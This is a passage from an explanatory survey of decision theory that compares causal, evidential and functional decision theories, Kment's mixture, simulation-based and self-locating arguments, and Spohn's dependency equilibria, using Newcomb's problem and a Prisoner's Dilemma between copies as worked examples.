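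Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, objects to this consequence. Suppose one deal pays you $1 if there is no miracle and costs you $1 if there is one. Another pays you $1 if the universe began as you think it did and costs you $1 if it didn't. On Gallow's theory, you should accept each deal. But the theory can't evaluate the two offered as a single deal, because no correct model contains everything the combined deal depends on. It is hard to see how you could be required to accept both deals separately but not together. Schwarz also asks why we can't combine two correct but partial models of the world's causes into a larger one.

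Another of Schwarz's objections concerns vaguer descriptions of the laws. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1, and is in fact 1, and a variable records only that some laws of this general form hold. Your choice, this variable and the beginning of the universe can now take any combination of values, so one model may contain all three. Suppose also that only the laws with a 0 would have led you to bet that some well-known event never happened, and that those laws would also have prevented the event. If you had made the bet, and the beginning and the general form of the laws had stayed the same, the number would have had to be 0. Schwarz concludes that on Gallow's account, if you had made the bet, the event would never have happened and you would have won. The account was supposed to rule out this kind of influence over the past.

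### Kment's mixture

Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, changes CDT and leaves Lewis's account of counterfactuals largely unchanged. He starts from another of Ahmed's bets. Let P be the claim that the past and the laws make it impossible for you to raise your arm now. If you raise it, you get $10 if P is true and lose $1 if P is false. If you don't, you get $1 if P is true and lose $10 if P is false.

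Raising your arm pays more whether P is true or false, just as keeping your token pays more whatever the copy does. But if you are certain of determinism, you know that raising your arm will lose you $1 and leaving it down will win you $1. Kment concludes that you should leave your arm down, and that the dominance argument fails here even though you have no influence over P.

His diagnosis is that an agent should never set aside facts it knows its decision doesn't affect, even for the sake of a supposition. Such *unaffected facts* include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the past. You should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it possible. From this, Kment derives a mixture of the two decision theories:

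value of an act = *w* × (its value by EDT if unaffected facts determine what you do) + (1 − *w*) × (its value by CDT if they don't)

Here *w* is your probability that unaffected facts determine what you do, given that they leave this act possible. For the token trade, suppose *w* is the same for both acts, and let *p* be your probability that the copy gives if nothing determines your act.

Giving: 200*w* + 200*p*(1 − *w*)

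Keeping: 100*w* + (100 + 200*p*)(1 − *w*) = 100 + 200*p*(1 − *w*)

Giving is better by 200*w* − 100 dollars, so you should give when *w* is above one half. Carlsmith's twins are certain that their code and inputs determine their choices, so for them *w* is 1 and giving is better by $100.

The weight *w* can differ from your confidence in determinism. Suppose you think it equally likely that the facts make you give, that they make you keep, and that they leave both acts open. You are then two-thirds confident that your act is settled. But to evaluate giving, you set aside the case where the facts make you keep. Two equally likely cases remain, so *w* is one half, and you have no reason to prefer either act.

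Under the mixture, which act is better can depend on whether you think the unaffected facts determine your act or only make it very likely. Kment considers a version of Newcomb's problem where you are 99 percent confident that the prediction is correct and at first think the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the unaffected facts give one of your acts a 99.99 percent chance without determining it, taking the closed box alone is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that they determine it, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

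Kment replies that we should expect a jump. As long as the facts leave both acts some chance, assuming that an act is possible gives you no new information. Once the facts settle which act you will do, assuming that an act is possible amounts to assuming that you will do it, which is strong evidence about the prediction. This explains the jump, but the consequences for software are still awkward. Suppose two programs run on chips whose physics allows one random error in a billion years. If they know this, they should keep their tokens according to Kment's theory, but on perfectly deterministic chips they should give them.

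James Joyce argues that if the past and the laws settle what you do, you aren't facing a choice, so you should evaluate your acts as if nothing settled them. On this view, you should keep your token in the token trade. Kment answers with a choice between two bets. The bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it isn't. The bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it isn't. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that even someone almost certain of determinism should take the second bet.

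Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent should ignore a result if it is certain that its act could produce that result only by breaking a law of nature. Under this rule, an agent in the token trade ignores the $0 and $300 payoffs and should therefore give. But Kment shows that adding an unrelated coin toss to a bet can make every payoff possible without breaking a law, which brings back the verdict the proposal was meant to avoid. The organizer of the token trade could do this by occasionally ignoring both moves and paying each player a random prize.

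### Which node does a decision set?

So far, we have asked what else would change if your decision changed, but we can also ask whether the decision is the right thing to change. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) studies this question using graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule that produces its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation it might observe.

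They draw two graphs for a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins with identical source code. In the physical graph, arrows run from the shared code to your policy and your twin's policy, from each policy to that player's decision, and from both decisions to the money. The logical graph is the same, except that it also has an arrow from your policy to your twin's.

The graphs differ because "changing your policy" can mean two things. It can mean changing the machine instructions that the code translates into on your computer alone, which doesn't affect your twin's computer. Or it can mean changing what the code translates into on every computer that runs it, which changes your twin's policy too.

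In the physical graph, as in Soares's, setting your decision doesn't change *p*, the probability that your twin gives. Setting your policy doesn't change *p* either, because the policy's only arrow leads to your own decision. Only setting the shared code changes both decisions. In the logical graph, setting your decision still doesn't affect your twin's, but setting your policy changes both. The table shows the value of each act in dollars.

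| What you set | Physical graph | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| Your decision | Give 200*p*, keep 100 + 200*p* | Give 200*p*, keep 100 + 200*p* |
| Your policy | Give 200*p*, keep 100 + 200*p* | Give 200, keep 100 |
| The shared code | Give 200, keep 100 | No separate node |

An agent that chooses a policy instead of a single act may still keep its token against a copy. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, to give the token away it also needs a graph in which its copy's policy depends on its own. An evidential decision theorist gives her token away whether or not the graph includes that dependence, because she treats her decision as evidence about the policies behind it rather than as an intervention.

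The physical graph has the advantage of being testable. We could override some twins' decisions at random, and we would find that their partners' decisions didn't change. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody has a comparable method, even in principle, for finding the arrows in a logical graph, because there is no formal theory of logical causes yet.

But an agent can't use this test to work out which intervention to imagine when it deliberates. Overriding a decision, like Lewis's small miracle, changes one player and leaves the code unchanged, whereas an agent ordinarily decides by running the code.

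## Does it help if the agent does not know which of the two it is?

In every calculation so far, the agent knew which player it was. But an exact copy has the same inputs as the original, so neither can tell from those inputs which of the two it is. Philosophers call this *self-locating uncertainty*. Some writers have used it to argue that a causal decision theorist can take one box in Newcomb's problem without changing her mind about what causes what.

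### You may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor works by simulating you. The simulation faces simulated boxes and chooses first, and if it takes only the closed box, the predictor puts the million in the real closed box. The simulation must not know that it is a simulation, because it might then choose differently from you, and the prediction would fail. So nothing you see rules out that you are the simulation. If you are, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

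Suppose you think you are as likely to be the simulation as the real person, and you want the real person to end up rich. If you are the simulation, taking only the closed box gains the real person $1,000,000. If you are real, it costs you the $1,000 in the open box. By the CDT formula, taking one box is better by:

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

This figure doesn't depend on what you expect the other version of you to do. Taking one box is better if you think there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that you are the simulation.

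The statistician Radford Neal says in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he had written a paper on this idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the idea independently in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He wanted to take the million "yet still believe the future doesn’t affect the past". In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he repeats that if you are the simulation, you affect the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

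Some readers suspect that the argument still involves backwards causation. Neal answered one of them in the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post that rediscovers the idea. He suggests treating the simulation and the real person as two people who make two decisions, the first of which affects the prediction. Not knowing which of them you are is odd, but it resembles knowing that you descend from someone famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Neal thinks CDT can handle both kinds of ignorance.

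### Does the predictor have to simulate you?

A predictor might use a simpler method than simulation, in which case you could not be the simulation. Aaronson answers that you could base your choice on anything you know. He imagines someone facing the boxes who remembers a summer camp, a counselor and some forbidden candy bars, counts the letters in three of the names, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee this can foresee anything else about you. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete" and regards anything that can make it as another copy of you.

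One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to foresee one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. The reader later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. This is a good objection, because most people don't choose by counting letters, and a predictor could use a cruder method and still predict them well.

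Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives different advice for different predictors. With present technology, someone could build a predictor that exploits statistical patterns in people's choices, and it could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that you should take both boxes from such a predictor, as CDT says. Nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and a participant who might be the simulation should take one box. Neal thinks CDT is right in both cases.

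He also finds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, it may be best to choose at random. Suppose, for example, that the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, each of which draws its own random numbers. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it. Taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times therefore raises your expected winnings by about eight cents compared with always taking one box.

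gRR, who defined CDT for constant programs with the Simulator and Correlator, also defended the simulation argument on LessWrong and listed four objections to it. The first was that the predictor might not simulate anyone. gRR replied that if the predictor is always right, the agent can't tell how it works and may as well assume simulation, but admitted that this was shaky. A reader answered that if no conscious simulation is running, the agent will know that it isn't one. That goes too far as well, since an agent may not know what is running. What matters for CDT is how likely the agent thinks it is that it is a simulation, and the predictor's record alone doesn't settle that.

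The second objection concerned a predictor that is right only 90 percent of the time. gRR pointed out that this description is incomplete, because a predictor that always expects people to take both boxes will be right 90 percent of the time if 90 percent of people do so. gRR preferred to think of a perfect prediction with random errors added. Neal's 2006 paper similarly imagines a careless assistant who makes mistakes after an accurate simulation has finished, in which case the simulation's choice still matters, but less.

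### Whose money does the simulation want?

gRR's third objection was that the simulation has to value something outside the simulation. The $499,500 depends on this. Suppose instead that you care only about what happens to *you*, whichever of the two you are. Carlsmith imagines that the predictor shuts the simulation down as soon as it has chosen. If you are the simulation, you then gain nothing from either choice. If you are real, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore better by:

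0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $500

gRR replied that the simulation has exactly the same experiences as the real agent, so it is the same self and values the same things. But agents with the same experiences can still want different things for themselves. One reader described an agent that cares only about how many gummy bears it personally eats and not about how many a copy eats. Both copies of this agent have the same goal in one sense, since each wants gummy bears for itself, but neither wants to feed the other.

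Defenders of the argument have mostly been open about the assumption. In a reply to a comment, Aaronson says that even a simulated you is trying, "by assumption", to maximize the earnings of the real you. Neal (2006) supposes either that the simulation has sympathy for the real person or that you had always intended to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* leaves open whether the assumption is reasonable and calls it a possible "failure point".

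It is fairly natural in Newcomb's problem. The simulation remembers your life and your plans for the money, and it can't spend anything itself. The argument is harder to make in the token trade, because there the copy is a player with winnings of its own.

### The token trade when you don't know your room

Suppose the organizer paints both rooms gray, so you can't tell whether you are the player from the red room or the green room, and you think each equally likely. As before, a causal decision theorist holds the other player's move fixed. The table shows how much giving your token, instead of keeping it, adds to what you care about.

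| What you care about | If you are the red player | If you are the green player | Expected gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own winnings, whoever you are | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| The red player's winnings, whoever you are | −$100 | $200 | $50 |
| Both players' winnings added together | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A selfish agent that doesn't know which player it is still keeps its token. Whichever player it is, it controls only that player's move, and giving the token away would cost that player $100. Learning which room it was in would therefore not change its choice.

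An agent that tries to maximize the two players' total winnings is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives, but it would also give if it knew which room it was in, and even if the other player were a stranger.

Self-locating uncertainty makes a difference only in the middle row, where the agent wants the red player to do well even if it turns out to be the green one. It would keep the token if it knew it was red and give it if it knew it was green. Since it doesn't know, it gives the token if its probability of being green is above one third. Such a preference could make sense if, for example, the green player were a simulation that the organizer deletes after the game, but this turns the token trade into something like Newcomb's problem.

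So uncertainty alone doesn't make a causal decision theorist cooperate with a copy. She also has to want the same player to win, whichever player she is. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He says that CDT correctly recommends defecting on the usual assumptions about what the players want, though he notes that these assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

gRR's fourth objection was that CDT still won't cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with another CDT agent whose goals are unrelated to its own. gRR's whole answer was "damn". Carlsmith gives an example of such a pair: you want to create flourishing utopias, and the people who copied you changed your copy's values so that it wants paperclips. You know that you want utopias, so you know which player you are. Yet you may both still decide in the same way, and your choice can be strong evidence about your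 copy's. An evidential decision theorist who thinks so will cooperate. A causal decision theorist has no uncertainty to appeal to, and making her less selfish wouldn't help unless she also came to value paperclips.

### Halfing and thirding

Even an agent with suitable values has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show why this can be difficult in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They ask whether some reasonable way of assigning these probabilities would always let CDT approve the *ex ante optimal policy*, the plan the agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began. They judge a plan as EDT does, by how well things should go given that the agent follows it. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box.

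In one example, a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the closed box with a probability of one half. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only the closed box. Planning to take only the closed box is worth $750,000 on average, and planning to take both is worth $251,000.

When you face the boxes, how likely is it that you are the simulation? This is a form of the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the experimenters make her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell which day it is when she wakes. How likely should she then think it is that the coin landed heads?

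*Halfers* say one half, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing since. *Thirders* say one third, because over many runs of the experiment, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Neal's 2006 paper describes a bet, offered at every awakening, that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, tails wins her $4 and heads costs her $3, so she gains 50 cents on average. A thirder values each bet at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents, and accepts. A halfer who values each bet separately expects to lose 50 cents and refuses.

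A halfer who follows evidential decision theory could also reason that if she accepts now, she will accept at any other awakening too, so tails would win her $4. A causal decision theorist evaluates only the present act, so she needs the thirder's probabilities to get the profitable answer.

The same thing happens with the 75 percent predictor. A halfer gives heads and tails one half each and divides the half for tails between the simulation and the real agent, so the probability of being the simulation is one quarter. A thirder gives one third to each of the three positions: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. By the CDT formula, taking one box is better by these amounts:

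Halfing: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250

Thirding: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = about $332,667

The halfer and the thirder both favor one box, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. They disagree if the prize is $2,500 instead of the million. Planning to take one box is then worth $1,875, and planning to take both is worth $1,625. The thirder still prefers one box, with an advantage of about $167, but the halfer prefers both, with an advantage of $125. There are one and a half agents on average. The thirder's figure is always the difference in value between the two plans divided by that average, so the thirder always favors the better plan here.

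### The absent-minded driver

gRR compared the simulation argument to the problem of the *absent-minded driver*, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied in 1997. A driver passes two intersections that look the same and can't remember, on reaching one, whether he has already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

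He can't plan to do different things at the two intersections, but he can choose a probability *c* of driving on. The plan's value is 4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *c* is two thirds.

Suppose he adopts this plan and arrives at an intersection. He always reaches the first and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so a thirder assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. He then applies CDT, assuming that he will follow the plan at any other intersection. If he is at the first and drives on, he will turn off at the second with probability 1/3, so driving on there has an expected value of 2.

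Driving on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Turning off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he had assumed the intersections were equally likely, driving on would be worth 1.5 and turning off 2, so he would have abandoned the plan. gRR thought it was wrong to assign probabilities to the two positions directly. The example supports the weaker claim that the right probabilities depend on the driver's own plan.

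Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with the thirder's probabilities, the best plan is always ratifiable by CDT when all the dependence is between exact copies, or between moments that the agent can't tell apart. But a worse plan may be ratifiable too. If the payoffs are instead 1 for turning off at the first intersection, 0 for turning off at the second, and 2 for driving past both, the driver should keep driving. But if he is sure that he turns off whenever he can, he must be at the first intersection. Driving on would take him to the second, where he would turn off and get 0 instead of 1, so he turns off now.

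### The sleeping twin

Cooper and colleagues wanted to extend the theorem to agents that merely resemble each other. In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories. Theodora wakes and chooses twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
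|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea may choose at random. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with this probability:

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

A simple mechanism would produce this arbitrary-looking formula. At each awakening, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 do what most of them do, and otherwise do the opposite. Over two awakenings there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's position would assign probability 6/7 to being simulated. Dorothea reasons as if Theodora ran these simulations, though Theodora doesn't actually run any.

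The best plan is to cooperate about 88 percent of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. CDT with the thirder's probabilities ratifies this plan. It also ratifies always defecting, worth about 2.08, and cooperating about 36 percent of the time, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst plan available to her. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because if all the simulations cooperate, a single one that defects doesn't change the majority, while the real Dorothea gains 2 by defecting.

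Simulations can't reproduce every kind of dependence exactly. In a second version of the example, the formula for Theodora contains a square root, which no finite number of simulated choices can match exactly. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can get arbitrarily close whenever the dependence is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the agent's policy makes only a small change in the other's. If the dependence also has a derivative, the agent can do without simulations by weighting each part of the world according to how strongly that part responds to small changes in its policy. Cooper and colleagues call this method *Generalised Generalised Thirding*.

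Under this method, CDT ratifies a policy exactly when the slope of expected utility toward every act is zero or negative at that policy. The best policy always passes this test, but a bad one can too. In the first version, the slope is also zero at the 36 percent plan, where expected utility is lowest. In the second version, the best policy is to cooperate for certain. With one choice of weights, Dorothea is 5/6 confident that she is one of Theodora's awakenings, and cooperating is then better by 1/6.

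These results are impressive, but they rely on two generous assumptions. The first, about values, is built into the definition of a decision problem, in which utility depends only on how events end and is always the agent's own. So when Dorothea considers that she may be Theodora, she still wants *Dorothea* to get the shorter sentence. This is the middle row of the table for the token trade. The definition excludes an agent that wants the best for whoever it happens to be.

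The second assumption is that an agent can give some probability to being someone whose observations differ from its own. Cooper and colleagues make this assumption because CDT can fail to ratify the best plan if twins wear shoes of different colors and each considers only the positions that match what she sees. In the original token trade, you would have to look at red walls and still think that you might be the player in the green room. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that acts as you do, but a causal decision theorist who can see the walls has little reason to agree.

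### One position at a time

Suppose the predictor is perfect and you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking one box is then better by $499,500 according to CDT and by $999,000, twice as much, according to EDT. In the token trade, an agent that cares only about the red player gains $50 by giving, compared with $100 against a mirror image. The factor of two arises because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, an agent that might be a simulation influences either its real act or the prediction, never both. An agent playing against a mirror image moves both players together.

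Halving the stakes doesn't change which act is better in these two games. But in High and Low, where both players do best if both pick High, it matters whether you control one player or both. Suppose you don't know which player you are, and you are 95 percent sure that the other picks Low. You still control only one player, so Low looks better, just as it did when you knew which one you were. You and your copy therefore both pick Low. If you controlled both players, as you do with a mirror image, you would pick High.

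When the dependence isn't continuous, there may be no reasonable self-locating beliefs under which causal decision theory supports the best plan. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best plan is never to drink.

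Suppose you follow this plan and know it. Then the wine isn't poisoned. If you are the real person, drinking is better by 1. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink, whatever the predictor does. So unless you are certain that you are the prediction, CDT tells you to drink, and the best plan isn't ratifiable. The proof assumes only that you give some probability to being any exact copy that exists and none to positions that can't occur, and that your act makes the same act by such a copy more likely. A causal decision theorist reasons the same way when she expects her copy to give its token and decides to keep her own.

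### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks that doubts about who you are can't rescue CDT. He grants that CDT may recommend one box to an agent that might be a simulation and cares about the real person, but he asks about agents who don't care about that person. Decision theorists don't usually tell people what to want, so a defender of CDT can't simply require the simulation to care. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, which he considers one of the strongest cases against CDT, the players care only about themselves.

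The twins may also know which one they are. If you wear a blue hat and your copy wears a red one, you aren't uncertain, but your choices may still be closely correlated. Similarly, a predictor might study your genes or watch many people who resemble you, without creating a copy that you might be. Carlsmith would still cooperate or take one box if the correlation were strong enough. Neal would take both boxes from a predictor that relied on statistics, so this objection won't persuade him. But these examples show that self-locating uncertainty can't make CDT agree with EDT in every case.

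His last objection is that uncertainty about being a simulation isn't what convinces him to take one box. He imagines practicing Newcomb's problem with Monopoly money as often as he likes. However he tries to trick the predictor, the closed box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both. When he then plays for real money, he expects taking one box to make him a millionaire, and he hasn't wondered whether he is simulated.

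Carlsmith is reporting his own intuitions, which a causal decision theorist may not share. He also admits that the practice rounds persuade him most when the predictor can predict his whims, such as choosing by the number of letters in a sentence. Aaronson would say that in those cases the predictor must be running a copy of Carlsmith.

In notes he sent to Carlsmith, Soares rejects the question of which copy you are. If two physical copies have the same observations, he thinks both are you and no further fact makes only one of them you. "Your" choice then takes place in both rooms, as it does with a mirror image. A causal decision theorist can accept this use of "you", but she will still count two runs of the program, neither of which affects the other.

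## Which decision theories treat a copy like a mirror image?

Several theories would have you give your token to a copy as readily as to a reflection. One of them is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it, CDT and EDT as versions of one formula:

value of *a* = sum over all *o* of P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is an outcome, and the hooked arrow means "in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*, the outcome is *o*". The theories differ in how the agent should construct that case.

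In the token trade, the theories disagree only about the probability that the copy gives if you give and the probability that it gives if you keep. CDT uses *p* for both. Its rivals use 1 and 0, as everyone does for a reflection. The rivals get these numbers in different ways, and the differences matter when the other player is an imperfect copy.

### Conditioning on the act

Suppose you follow EDT and are 30 percent confident that you will give. Since the copy always matches you, you assign 30 percent to both giving, 70 percent to both keeping, and zero to a mismatch. To evaluate giving, you discard the cases where you keep, which leaves only "both give", and you scale its probability up to 100 percent. This step uses only the zero probability of a mismatch, not any information about causes or code.

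The same step can link your choice to a stranger's. Neal imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who can each either cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Alice thinks they are both typical embezzlers, but doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate. If she cooperates, that gives her reason to think the fraction is higher, and so that Sue is more likely to cooperate.

Suppose Alice starts out thinking that every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that Sue cooperates is then 2/3 if Alice cooperates and 1/3 if she doesn't. By the EDT formula, cooperating is better by about $332,000. In the token trade, the same probabilities make giving worth $133 and keeping worth $167, so an evidential decision theorist would keep her token.

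Neal points out that Alice's ignorance is essential. If she knew that exactly half of all embezzlers cooperate, each choosing independently, her own choice would give her no information about Sue.

### Assuming that equal reasoners agree

Hofstadter proposed superrationality in *Scientific American* in 1983. A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that such players facing the same problem reach the same answer. In the token trade, a superrational player rules out the $300 and $0 results before comparing payoffs, and gives. The philosophers Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen defended the similar idea that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn calls this the "mirror principle" in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007).

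An evidential decision theorist believes that the players' choices will match, but new evidence could overturn that belief. Hofstadter thinks the match follows from what it is to reason perfectly, so the players need not be copies or even have much in common.

The shared answer can be a probability. If both players give with probability *c*, each expects:

200*c*² + 300*c*(1 − *c*) + 100(1 − *c*)² = 100 + 100*c*

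The expected payoff is highest when *c* is 1, so both should give. But if a lone keeper got $1,000 instead of $300, each would expect 100 + 800*c* − 700*c*², and the best *c* would be 4/7, worth about $329. In Hofstadter's example, there are twenty people, and a person wins a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. Each should send one with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 percent chance that exactly one person does. Exact copies can follow such advice only if they draw different random numbers.

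A causal decision theorist can accept that perfect reasoners agree, but she thinks they agree on keeping. To argue from their agreement to cooperation, one must also claim that if she had concluded "give", the other player would have too.

### Acting for what would be so

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defends that claim in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He imagines a deterministic universe, where some possible states a billion years ago would lead, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being up now. If, on a whim, he would like the actual state to have been one of those, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it neither causes nor changes the ancient state. Still, if he were to raise it, the state would have been of that kind, and he thinks he has as much choice about this as about the position of his hand, which was also settled long ago.

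He then applies this "would be-if" relation to a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. A lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. He assumes both players can find the correct answer. If he were to cooperate as a correct solver of the problem, cooperating would be what correct solvers do, and his opponent would cooperate too. He compares this with predicting someone's answer to a sum by adding the numbers yourself.

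Drescher says the talk doesn't present a convincing theory of this relation, although his book *Good and Real* sketches one. He also knows of no entirely satisfactory account of how it applies to people who reason imperfectly. The details matter because if he can raise his hand for the sake of the distant past, it isn't clear why he shouldn't give up smoking for the sake of not having been born with a harmful gene. A theory has to apply the relation to the other player's reasoning but not to the gene.

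### Setting the output of a function

FDT draws this line by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function. It developed from Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which told agents to choose as if they determined the result of the abstract computation they carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares define the newer theory this way:

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

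P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed, V for the value of the outcome, and E for an expected value. "FDT(P, G, *x*)" appears twice. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. On the right, it is a node in the agent's own model that represents the still unknown result of this calculation. The formula for CDT instead has do(Act = *a*) on the right, where "Act" is what the agent's body does.

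In the graph for the token trade, F is the function's output. Arrows run from F to your move and the copy's move, and from both moves to the money.

1. Set F to "give". Both moves become "give", and you get $200.
2. Set F to "keep". Both moves become "keep", and you get $100.
3. Return "give", because $200 is more.

The node F plays the same role as the wire in the first version of the game, but it represents a mathematical fact, not anything in either room.

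Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence* and illustrate it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. They need not have a common cause, since aliens could have discovered arithmetic on their own. What a clerk copies down from one calculator's display also depends on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

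Occasional errors don't remove the link between your move and the copy's. If a stray particle sometimes reverses the copy's move, FDT assigns each act the same value as EDT does, so giving is better as long as reversals happen less than a quarter of the time.

### Putting the decision before the act

Spohn once argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that even a causal decision theorist should take only one. He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it, and illustrates the difference with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you get the money whether or not you then drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink it, so it seems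 that you can't really intend to.

If the graph includes your drinking but not your decision to drink, nothing you do at noon affects the scan. Spohn adds an earlier node for your decision, with one arrow to the scan and another to the drinking. In this graph, deciding to drink causes both the payment and the illness, and the payment is worth the illness. He calls a model that includes the agent's own decision *reflexive*. He uses the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with the prediction in place of the scan. All the arrows are ordinary causal ones, so Spohn believes he is still following CDT.

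Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, extends this approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the token trade, if a single decision caused both moves, giving would be worth $200 and keeping $100. Whether a single decision did cause both depends on timing. If you decided before someone copied you, your decision caused both moves, and any causal decision theorist can agree. If you and your copy each decided afterward, there were two decisions, and neither caused the other.

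Spohn says that in Newcomb's problem you may have been committed to one box all along and only discover this by thinking about it, just as you believed that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked you. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's idea suits a deterministic program better than a person, because the program's code determined its answer before it was copied. But code can determine an answer long before the program has worked it out, and it seems a stretch to call that an earlier decision.

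### Dependency equilibria

Spohn also changed the standard of stability used in game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing their move while the other's stays the same. The only Nash equilibrium in the token trade is for both players to keep their tokens. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players' moves may be correlated, and each player evaluates a move by what the other will probably do given that move. Every move a player might make must be at least as good as the alternatives by that standard.

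Spohn works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the token trade divided by 100. In one family of equilibria, each player gives with probability *x*. The other player gives with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if you give, and *x*/2 if you keep. In dollars:

Giving: 200 × (1 + *x*)/2 = 100 + 100*x*

Keeping: 100 + 200 × *x*/2 = 100 + 100*x*

For example, when *x* is one half, a giver's partner gives 75 percent of the time, a keeper's partner gives 25 percent of the time, and both moves are worth $150. When *x* is 1, both players always give, and each gets $200.

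When *x* is 0, both always keep. This is also an equilibrium, so the definition allows cooperation without requiring it. In the special case of exact copies, if they match however small the chance of giving becomes, giving is always worth $200 and keeping $100, so mutual giving is the only equilibrium.

*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies cases between Nash and dependency equilibria, in which a graph specifies which players' moves may depend on each other. The main philosophical objection to dependency equilibria, which appears in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, is that a player's choice in a causal model is an intervention from outside the model. If so, deciding removes the correlation that the players were relying on. Spohn can show that cooperation is stable for players who think their moves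 are linked, but a causal decision theorist will say that they should stop thinking so when they choose.

### The gene and the termites

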